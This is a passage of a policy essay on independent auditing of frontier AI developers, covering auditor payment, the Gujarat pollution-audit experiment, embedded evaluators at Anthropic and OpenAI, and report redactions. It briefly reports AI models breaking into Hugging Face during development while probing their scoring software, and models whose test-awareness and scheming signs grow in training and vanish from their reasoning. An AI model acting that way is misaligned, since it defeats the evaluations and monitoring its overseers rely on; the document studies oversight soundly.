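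Britain comes closest to having the public tester that the plan calls for. The UK AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. But one CBRN test of a single model would occupy about 100 people for a month at the top of the experts' range. The institute already ran short of time on Astra, and it cannot insist on access, a power that Stein and colleagues expect a public body to have.

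The EU's AI Office has that power but fewer specialists. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports 36 people in the unit that would use the new powers. Buying tests from contractors makes sense for a team that small, but its staff still have to tell a good assessment from a bad one, which is hard if they have never run such a test. Stein and colleagues advise public bodies to build their skills by doing audits themselves, so the office should run at least a few of the critical tests with its own staff.

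In the United States, money is the smaller problem, and OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more funding, according to ABC News. The harder problem is the judging step, which the plan assigns to a public body on the assumption that it will be independent. Stein and colleagues list politicisation among the exceptions. The centre can still collect good evidence, but its reviews of American models are unpublished and it is close to the White House, so outsiders cannot tell whether its judgement is free of political pressure.

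This weakens the case for making a government the only judge, but not the case for involving it, because it has classified knowledge that private firms lack. It would be better to add a second judge. The centre could keep its role in critical tests, but a law could require it to show the same evidence to appointed specialists with security clearances, who would report separately. Officials could still suppress one of the reports, but they would find it harder to hide that the two judges disagreed.

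## Who chooses and pays the auditor

AI companies currently tend to choose and pay the private auditors who examine them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* reports that in early December 2026, the six companies behind the White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026). The pledge is voluntary, each company hires its own auditors, and the audits have no completion deadline. The companies have until 31 January to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place, so they may choose their auditors a month before deciding what the auditors will check.

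In an "auditee-pays" arrangement, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. This is normal in accounting and many other fields, but it has a well-known weakness.

### Why an auditor might go easy on a client

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can also replace it, which gives the auditor a reason to soften its findings. An auditor that finds a serious fault knows that a blunt report could delay a product, and that the company could respond by hiring someone else next year. Companies also learn which auditors are easy to please, so strict auditors lose business even if nobody ever asks for a false report.

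Suppose an auditor makes $1 million a year in profit from a client and expects to keep that client for five more years unless its report is harsh. If an honest report would be harsh, writing one costs the auditor $5 million. If a softened report would cost it $20 million in fines and lost business once exposed, softening is more profitable whenever the chance of exposure is below 25%.

Reputation and liability are supposed to raise that chance and that cost. An auditor's name has value only while readers believe its reports, so one scandal can drive away every client. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, went out of business after the fraud at Enron came to light, but the threat of losing its clients had not prevented the fraud.

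Reputation works best when mistakes are discovered quickly and clients want accurate reports. Neither condition is certain in AI. A dangerous flaw might not cause harm for years, and outsiders can't see the evidence the auditor saw. A company that needs an audit only to satisfy a customer or a rule may care more about getting the certificate than about its accuracy. Liability is difficult to apply because a court would have to decide what a competent auditor should have found, with few settled standards to guide it. A small nonprofit also couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe it failed to foresee.

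Threats also do little to reduce bias that auditors don't notice in themselves. Psychologists have argued that people deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial, however honest they mean to be.

A company can withhold access to its models as well as money. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators need good relations with developers to get access to future models, which gives even an evaluator that takes no fees, such as METR, a reason to avoid harsh findings.

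### The Gujarat experiment

Four economists tested a remedy in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state's High Court introduced outside pollution audits in 1996 because ordinary inspections were not working. A plant with high pollution potential hires an audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution, and reports once a year to the state pollution regulator.

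The rules look strict as written. Audit teams need new certification every two years and can audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator can decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports. It can also close a plant that submits no audit and cut off its water and electricity.

Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. For most plants, the visits and laboratory tests alone would have cost more than that, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

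The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Chance decided which plants in each region would follow new rules. According to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study, 233 did, which left 240 under the old system as a control group. The new rules had four parts:

- Each plant had to use an auditor that the experiment assigned to it at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool. The fee was high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
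- An independent agency made unannounced back-checks, measuring the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that the chance of a back-check was 20%.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate their readings were, judged by the back-checks.

Near the end of the second year, the same agencies also checked a random sample of control plants. These checks showed how honest the ordinary audits were, but did not affect the auditors' pay.

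In the control group, which kept the old system, auditors falsely reported a plant as within the legal limit in 29% of readings. Many of these false readings were just under the limit. The new rules cut the share by 23 percentage points, to about 6%, a fall of roughly 80%. The 29% and 6% are shares of all readings, not of violations. Some of the remaining false readings may be due to daily changes in pollution rather than dishonesty.

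The errors also got smaller. Control auditors' readings averaged 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) below the back-checks. The new rules raised auditors' readings relative to the back-checks by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, closing 50% to 70% of the gap.

Some audit firms in Gujarat worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules. The terms of the job therefore changed what auditors wrote, which matters for the argument over METR because that argument has mostly been about the character and friendships of its staff.

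Pollution itself also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants cut the most, probably because the regulator keeps its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a single package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The parts seem to depend on each other. Random assignment stops a plant from dismissing a strict auditor, but an auditor whom the plant can't dismiss could demand extra money for a good report, and a fixed fee makes that harder. A generous fee alone might not make a lazy auditor more careful. An earlier study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. Duflo and colleagues also have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy in the second year had a separate benefit.

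### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. The incentive problem applies to AI too, because developers can choose and drop their evaluators just as the plants could, but the remedy is harder to copy.

The back-checks depended on a measurement that everyone accepted. Two teams could test the same chimney for the same pollutant and compare their results with a legal limit. AI has no such agreed measurement. For example, tests for cheating by the UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan ranked OpenAI and Anthropic in opposite orders. If an auditor's pay depended on agreeing with a second evaluator, the auditor could lose money for using a better test. It might also start guessing what the other evaluator would find.

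Some parts of an AI audit can be checked. A second team can run the same test on the same version of a model, confirm that the company encrypts its stored copies, or find out whether the released model is the one the auditor tested. But if two competent evaluators disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release, the disagreement doesn't show which of them was careless.

Another way to check an auditor is to plant a fault. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012), in which an overseer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. In AI, an overseer could have someone train a harmful behavior into a test model, or switch off one safeguard, without telling the auditor. The overseer would then know what the auditor should find, without needing an industry-wide measure of safety. But the developer would probably have to help, and might warn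 an auditor it liked. A planted fault could also be easier to find than one that arose naturally.

Random back-checks are also less likely to reach an AI evaluator, because there are few AI audits. An auditor with 15 plants, each with a 20% chance of a back-check, has about a 96% chance of being checked at least once. An AI evaluator with two clients would have only a 36% chance. The overseer should therefore back-check part of nearly every frontier audit instead of a small random sample of audits. Assigning auditors at random also helps less when only two or three organisations can do the work.

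The plants had a reason to react to honest reports, because the regulator often punished violations. A developer under a voluntary accord can release a model despite a critical audit. Better pay rules would still make the report more accurate, but the fall in pollution is weak evidence that developers would act on it.

### Accountants and credit rating agencies

American public companies pay their own financial auditors, but those auditors are subject to public oversight. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit. The PCAOB decides which auditors may audit public companies, reviews samples of their work, and investigates and fines them. Public companies and brokers must fund it through fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, oversees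 it. The law also limits the other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit.

US companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Three former SEC chairmen wanted to make companies change auditors at regular intervals, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The United States therefore has something like Gujarat's back-checks without its random assignment. The Gujarat experiment never tested back-checks alone, so it can't show how well they work without random assignment. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives. Gujarat has since enacted one. Its regulator adopted random assignment and accuracy checks in January 2015, according to 3ie.

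Credit rating agencies show how badly things can go wrong when audited companies pay their auditors. Before the 2008 crisis, banks paid government-designated agencies to rate their securities. Kalkar and colleagues recount that a bank that didn't get the top rating, AAA, from one agency could try another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities built on risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed.

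Research on rating agencies suggests that money influenced their ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a study comparing an agency paid by the companies it rated with an agency paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Another study found that, within a single agency, the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them.

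In 2008 New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to agree to charge for ratings upfront. An agency could then earn something even if a bank disliked its rating and hired another agency. AI developers could also pay evaluators in advance, but a developer could still quietly try several and publish only the most favorable report. To prevent this, developers would have to name every evaluator they hired and say whether each one finished its evaluation.

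### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture has the payment problem and a larger one. In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting firm as its first embedded evaluator, an outsider with access comparable to an employee's. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, studying their behaviour and testing safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

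Anthropic will pay directly for its independent evaluator's work. The company wrote in its announcement that the money should come from a shared pool or from government, but that neither source exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

The two companies also do a lot of other business together. Anthropic earlier announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 of Accenture's staff on Claude. Stanciuc notes that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

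On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation work, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter that sets a stricter standard. Under the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and keep their funding after an unflattering report. Accenture seems clearly to fail the first condition.

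Anthropic sets looser requirements in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which states that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture may well meet this standard, since it is big enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client. But Accenture also sells services built on Claude, and a damaging report on Claude could hurt those sales no matter who paid for it. Moving the fee into a shared pool would therefore leave this larger conflict in place.

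The arrangement has some points in its favor. Anthropic disclosed the problem itself, and waiting for ideal funding would mean less outside evaluation in the meantime. Accenture knows how businesses use AI, and most safety nonprofits don't. Anthropic has given a METR team employee-like access, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. SecureBio is another of Anthropic's evaluators.

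Having several evaluators helps only if their work overlaps. Otherwise, if Anthropic assigns the questions, it can send the awkward ones to the most lenient evaluator.

### Other ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues discuss several ways to reduce a company's influence over its auditor, but they recommend none of them because there is little evidence about which would work best.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who selects the auditor | How it could fail |
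|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee-pays | The developer | The developer | The auditor softens its findings to keep the client |
| Federal clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse | Careless developers stay out, or officials interfere |
| Pooled fund for IVOs | Developers, by law | An independent fund administrator | Lawmakers don't create it, or industry captures it |
| Public money | Taxpayers | A public body | Officials cut the budget or steer the work |
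| Philanthropy | Donors | Usually the developer, by granting access | Donors have stakes in AI, or developers refuse access |
| Insurance | The insurer, out of premiums | The insurer | The insurer ignores harm that its policy doesn't cover |

**A federal clearinghouse.** *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit private auditors and assign them to audits. Developers that opt in would pay a fee, and the plan also aims to give new auditors a steady source of funding. The Federation prefers private auditors under federal oversight to testing by a federal agency, partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of such agencies. But a president could also put pressure on the federal body that assigns the auditors.

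The opt-in fee is the other weak point. A developer that expects a bad result has the most reason to stay out, and one that dislikes its report could leave and stop paying. The plan would work better if large customers refused to buy from developers that hadn't joined.

**A pooled fund.** Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund to support licensed evaluators (IVOs). Developers would have to pay into it according to how much evaluation their models need. A fund administrator would collect the money, and neither developers nor IVOs would help run the fund.

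To choose an IVO, the administrator would invite bids that include a plan for the evaluation. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would oversee the choice. It would look first at skill, security and staffing, and compare prices only among bidders that meet those requirements. If several bidders qualify, they could take turns. A developer could object that an IVO has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a skill, but couldn't pick a replacement.

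The fund would pay the IVO in stages as it completed agreed parts of the work. The IVO would get no bonus for a favourable result. It would also get none for finding more failures, because that would reward exaggeration. Gujarat avoided this problem by paying auditors for accuracy, so they gained nothing by overstating pollution. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the developer nor the original evaluator could block that work.

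Some regulators in other industries already make companies pay for reviews without letting them control the result. American drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992. Britain's financial regulator can order an outside review of a firm, appoint the reviewer and make the firm pay.

A levy needn't be large. A 0.1% levy on American generative AI revenue in 2024 would have raised about $25 million, two and a half times the annual budget of the American government's testing centre.

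This proposal is the closest to the Gujarat system, since it takes both the choice and the payment of the auditor away from the company. It is also the hardest to set up, because it needs a law, a new institution and enough qualified evaluators to give the committee a real choice. If only one organisation can test a model for help with dangerous viruses, the committee will have to choose it even if it also works for the developer. The fund administrator would also be a tempting target for lobbying because it would control most of the money in the field.

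**Public money.** Paying auditors from taxes removes the developer's financial hold on them, and the British institute shows that a government can fund good testing this way. But the auditor then depends on politicians, with the risks that the American centre has already run into. Kalkar and colleagues also consider public funding unfair, because the companies create the risk and take the profits and so should pay for the checks. Governments and companies can also share the cost. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and carmakers. Separate committees, independent of the sponsors, evaluate its projects.

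**Philanthropy.** Donations let evaluators work without fees from developers and study questions that no customer would pay for. But some donors also invest in AI companies. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded a charity that funded those companies' inspectors. The comparison raises a fair point about public trust, but it doesn't show that any donor has changed a finding.

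Philanthropic funding also leaves the choice of evaluator mostly with the developer. A donor can pay METR's salaries, but as long as access is voluntary, OpenAI can still turn METR away.

Brundage and colleagues think having insurers pay for audits deserves particular attention. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk and loses customers if it overestimates one, so it has good reason to want an accurate audit. It could choose the auditor and include the cost of the audit in the developer's premium.

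This works best for harms that are common and moderate in size. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion and an AI system causes $100 billion of damage, the insurer bears only 1% of the loss, so it has little reason to pay for a thorough study of such disasters. A law requiring developers to carry high coverage would give it more reason, though perhaps no insurer would offer that coverage. A developer could also shop for a lenient insurer, as banks shopped for ratings.

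### What a developer can do before there is a law

Choosing the auditor probably matters more than paying it. A company has little leverage over an auditor it pays but can't dismiss, and a company that controls access can put pressure on an evaluator it doesn't pay. The Gujarat experiment can't confirm this, because it changed both who chose the auditors and who paid them, but Britain's financial reviews are based on the same idea.

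A developer could voluntarily give up much of its power to choose its auditor. Meta, for example, set up an irrevocable trust to fund its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. The trust started with $130 million for six years. It holds the board members' contracts, and the trustees have to agree before one ends. An AI developer could pay several years of evaluation costs into a similar trust and let the trustees choose the evaluators. Meta's board still relies on the company to top up the trust, so this kind of independence lasts only until the money runs out.

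Developers that insist on choosing their own auditors this December could at least sign them to multi-year contracts, pay a fixed fee in advance, and give up the right to cancel because of a finding. They could also publish those terms, along with any other business they do with the auditor. A developer that replaced its auditor would then have to explain why.

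## What the auditor may see and publish

Even an auditor with secure funding can produce a useless report if the company shares too little information or can cut parts of the report. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI speeds up the company's research. How much readers can trust such a report depends on the terms the company and the auditor agree on before the work begins.

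### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how much an audit can establish, not how safe the company is. A careless company could undergo a high-level audit, which would reveal its carelessness more reliably than a lower-level one.

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly examines a particular system's properties and relies heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's claims, and looks at risks from the company as a whole.

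An AAL-3 auditor assumes even less and covers the full range of relevant systems, internal processes and risks. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out deception by the company about anything important. These top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so Brundage and colleagues want leading companies to fund research on them and host early trials.

Take OpenAI's claim that it monitors every internal use in which Astra can operate tools. The levels would allow roughly these conclusions:

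| Level | What the auditor might have | What it could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The company's description of its monitoring, logs that the company selected, and a test of one monitor | The monitor caught most of the test cases, and the documents are consistent with the claim |
| AAL-2 | Logs that the auditor selected, interviews with staff, and direct tests of several systems | No unmonitored use turned up, assuming that the company listed all its systems |
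| AAL-3 | Its own list of systems, built from computing, network and access records | The company monitors every use in its records, and hiding one would have meant falsifying several kinds of record |
| AAL-4 | Measurements that don't depend on the company's records | The company monitors every such use |

The claim is hard to confirm because it covers "every" use, so the auditor needs a complete list of uses. Refuting it is much easier, since one unmonitored use is enough and even an AAL-1 auditor might happen to find one. A low-level audit can therefore disprove the claim, but it provides only weak support if it finds no fault.

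### Why evaluators want to work inside the company

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested nearly finished models over the internet. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has given outside teams early versions of its models since GPT-4 and let them use their own methods.

Tests of a finished model can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during development, so testing the final version could not have prevented the break-in. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and rules, which outsiders can't test if they only have access to the model.

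Evaluators who see only the finished model may also miss changes that occurred during training. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, which found that the model's open references to being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. Signs of scheming can grow during training and then disappear from the model's written reasoning.

An embedded assessment is meant to fill these gaps by giving evaluators employee-like access to systems, staff and documents, usually in the company's offices.

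### The first two embedded assessments

In March 2026, a single METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing how the company monitors its AI agents. METR described one flaw the employee found as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is good evidence that working inside a company reveals things that remote testing would miss. The employee also found a bug that left some agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours.

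According to *Red teaming Anthropic's internal agent monitoring systems*, Anthropic has since fixed some of the other flaws, and METR judged that none of them severely undermined the main claims in the company's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's findings filled 26 pages. Only Anthropic received the full version, and only some METR staff received a redacted one.

The assessment covered only some of Anthropic's monitoring. METR's published account doesn't mention any check on what Anthropic's staff do when a monitor raises an alert, so it can't show whether they would have stopped a dangerous agent in time.

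In July and August, METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's models had behaved during the Hugging Face break-in. They planned to spend two days on site but needed six, because early drafts of their report raised new questions. The evidence included about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries. That was too much for people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 in usage fees.

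The investigators could not query the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly. They still identified one of the models' main motivations, a drive to understand the software that scored their work. When they found limitations in the first set of transcripts, OpenAI gave them a fuller set, which would probably have been harder to arrange from outside.

### Seven choices in setting up an embedded assessment

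Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven choices. They focus on risks from a company's own use of AI, because recent incidents came from that use and outsiders have the most trouble seeing it.

| Choice | Main options | What they recommend for now |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on what agents can do; alignment (whether models pursue the aims their developers intend) | All of these, at a minimum |
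| Access | Computer systems, staff, documents | All of these, on the same footing as employees who do similar work |
| Duration | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| Timing | At the company's discretion, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Ongoing, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| Terms | Access rights, security, independence, legal protection | Agreement on all of them before work starts |
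| Disclosure | Nothing, a notice that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Escalation | No procedure, a senior employee, the board, or a government body | A senior employee, then the board |

Evaluators need several kinds of access because each can correct the others. An engineer may describe a safety check that nobody wrote down, the logs show whether staff carry it out, and a direct test shows whether it works. But employees may censor themselves in interviews, or move sensitive conversations to channels that the evaluators can't see.

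AI developers change their systems constantly, so an audit finding can soon be out of date. Continuous assessment has precedents in other industries. The American nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and bank examiners have a permanent presence at US banks with more than $500 billion in assets.

But there aren't enough evaluators to do this everywhere. METR has placed six of its 35 or so employees at Anthropic. At that rate, five developers would take up almost the whole organisation. Regular reviews that last as long as the work requires, with extra ones after specified events, are more realistic for most companies. Charnock and colleagues suggest these as a fallback.

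If the company decides when each review happens, it can invite evaluators when it expects good results. Unannounced visits would prevent this, but a company needs time to vet visitors and set up secure access. Evaluators who already work in the building could make spot checks more easily.

### The pledges of September 2026

Amodei's September pledge of ongoing access for outside evaluators covered more than testing finished models. In the wording Gyges quotes, evaluators would also verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

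Anthropic has carried out the central part of its pledge. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic is also in early talks with other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face.

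METR's study of Anthropic's research began on 12 August, before the pledge, and ended on 29 October. It took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

OpenAI has done less than Altman promised. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It presented them as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of employee-level access.

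Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will test claims, including that training did not reward models for working against their developers and that models have not tried to do so during internal use. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

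Mowshowitz is right about the wording. OpenAI gives assessors "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, depending on the project, and employees usually have broader access. But six people working for four months could put in up to 24 person-months, compared with less than one for METR's first visit to Anthropic. If OpenAI lets Apollo follow up on its findings, its assessment could be more thorough than either of the first two.

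### Who controls the report

A company can influence an auditor's report by changing its conclusions, removing facts, or blocking it. Changing the conclusions or blocking the report is hard to defend, but removing facts is sometimes necessary. Most of the recent arguments are about how much a company should be allowed to remove.

In its study of Anthropic, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had redacted information and whether a finding depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

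METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can see part of the evidence. Bot Mutiny reports that the models' scores on a broad index of capabilities have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, and nobody outside can check METR's interpretation.

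The same access also let METR notice a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's report that ordinary readers could not have seen. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the private version was less certain and gave a best estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

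The difference matters because one of Anthropic's own danger thresholds includes a doubling in the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A heavily redacted report can therefore still be useful if the evaluator is free to disagree with the company in public.

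Amodei proposed narrower limits in September. A company could remove material that is security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged, or confidential to someone else, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions fits these limits. But "commercially sensitive" could describe most of what a developer knows about its own research, and outsiders can't easily prove why a company removed something.

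It helps if the evaluator also judges the redactions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR compared the redacted report with the original and assessed the company's choices against four criteria. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) made only a general statement that, except where noted, companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Charnock and colleagues observe that the report did not mark every omission. Readers therefore have to trust METR's view of what was important.

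OpenAI's agreement with Apollo has caused a dispute over interviews. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may not request redactions just because a finding is unfavourable.

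The rule on interviews has a reasonable purpose, since an employee can be mistaken about another team's work. But employees are also the most likely to contradict the official account, and they may know things that aren't recorded anywhere. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. Kalkar and colleagues warn that tensions over publication already threaten the independence of embedded evaluations.

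A partial solution is to write different versions for different readers. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. Kalkar and colleagues propose five tiers:

- The company and the body that licenses evaluators receive everything.
- People who settle a dispute receive the parts that bear on it.
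- Developers and the businesses that use their models each receive the findings about their own systems.
- Standards bodies and policymakers receive anonymous patterns from many evaluations.
- The public receives a statement of what the evaluators tested, the result and its limits.

With such an arrangement, someone other than METR and Anthropic could have read the evidence behind the November estimate and checked whether METR had interpreted it sensibly.

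### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard for outside evaluations, sets minimum conditions for the evaluator's independence, access, and openness about its methods. Unlike the assurance levels, it doesn't grade the result, so an evaluation could meet AEF-1 and still support only an AAL-1 conclusion.

An evaluator can cite the standard when a company offers poor terms, but the minimum terms it sets can also become the usual offer. Bak-Coleman's criticism that AEF-1 is too lenient about jobs, family ties and investments applies especially to embedded evaluators, because they work beside the company's staff every day.

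The Forum sets separate conditions for embedded evaluators, which Accenture seems to fail because of its commercial ties. These conditions also require the evaluator to have full editorial control. The company can correct errors and ask for redactions, but the evaluator decides what the report concludes. Work like Goodfire's, which is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, may improve safety, but the public shouldn't count it as an independent check unless Goodfire also controls what it publishes.

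### Who acts on the findings

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. METR's public account of its March visit to Anthropic describes no procedure for handling a refusal by the company to fix a flaw. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious flaws, but it could have chosen not to.

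Charnock and colleagues want each developer to make a senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accountable for the response to an evaluation. That person may have reasons to play down bad news, so serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body. The developer would also publish which recommendations it accepts, a timetable for carrying them out, and its reasons for rejecting the rest. Evaluators who stay on site can then test whether the fixes work.

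They would eventually add a government body for the most serious cases, but expect this to be difficult while assessments are voluntary, because companies might refuse to take part. That is probably true, but without such a body, evaluators have little recourse other than publishing if a board ignores them.

Disputes can also arise before any findings, when a company refuses access. Kalkar and colleagues would have evaluators write down, before testing begins, what evidence they need. If the company objected, it would have to propose an alternative, and a neutral arbitrator would make a binding decision. Evaluators could also conclude that there is "insufficient evidence". This rule is useful because a company could otherwise hide a weakness and receive a report that mentions no problems.

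### Trade secrets and evaluators who become insiders

Working on site exposes evaluators to more trade secrets, but it can also be safer, because the company doesn't have to send passwords and sensitive files to an organisation with weaker security. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in a lockable room and can read a bank's systems without changing them. In American patent cases, anyone reviewing the other side's source code has to read it on that side's secured computers, in a lawyer's office, and can't take copies.

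Evaluators might also take what they know to a competitor, but a company can require them to wait before joining one. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator under such a rule could be less of a risk than an employee who is free to leave for a rival.

These measures deal well with leaks, but they don't settle what the evaluator can publish. The more secrets an evaluator sees, the more of its evidence the company may want to redact. Companies also worry about lawsuits. After a data breach at Capital One, a court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the breach. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers will largely have to accept such risks, since an assessment that could never embarrass a company would provide no assurance.

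The objection that evaluators become insiders is harder to answer. People who spend months in an office make friends there and may start to see its habits as normal. Evaluators could rotate between companies, but each newcomer would have to learn the systems, and METR found that some flaws are hard to see without that knowledge. Having colleagues who don't work at the company review the findings takes less effort and lets the experienced evaluators stay.

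Kalkar and colleagues raise the broader concern that embedding leads evaluators to study the questions that matter to developers and neglect how AI affects the people who use it. This is a reason to also fund other kinds of evaluation.

Gyges's strongest point is that Anthropic can revoke METR's access, whereas the bank supervisors to whom Amodei compared METR have legal authority. A contract can't give an evaluator that authority, but it can make withdrawing access slow and public.

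### What an evaluation agreement should contain

A company and an evaluator should settle these points in writing before the work starts, and publish as much of the agreement as they can:

- **Scope.** The claims under test, the versions and systems that the evaluation covers, and the assurance level that the report is meant to support.
- **Access.** The same access as employees who do similar work, written reasons for any refusal, and a neutral person to settle disputes by a deadline.
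- **Time.** A minimum number of staff and days, a right to extend the work if something unexpected turns up, and a list of events after which the company must call the evaluators back.
- **Security.** Rules on devices, notes and copies, and a waiting period before an evaluator can join the company or a competitor.
- **Independence.** Disclosure of financial and personal ties, and a review of the findings by colleagues who don't work on site.
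- **Publication.** Editorial control for the evaluator, with a short, fixed period in which the company can correct errors and request redactions on listed grounds. Charnock and colleagues mention an exit clause that would let a company block publication, but such a clause would defeat the purpose of a public assessment.
- **Redactions.** The evaluator's right to state what kind of material is missing and whether a conclusion depends on it, and a full version for the board.
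- **Interviews.** Protection for employees who speak frankly, and the right to report that staff disputed the company's account even when the details must stay private.
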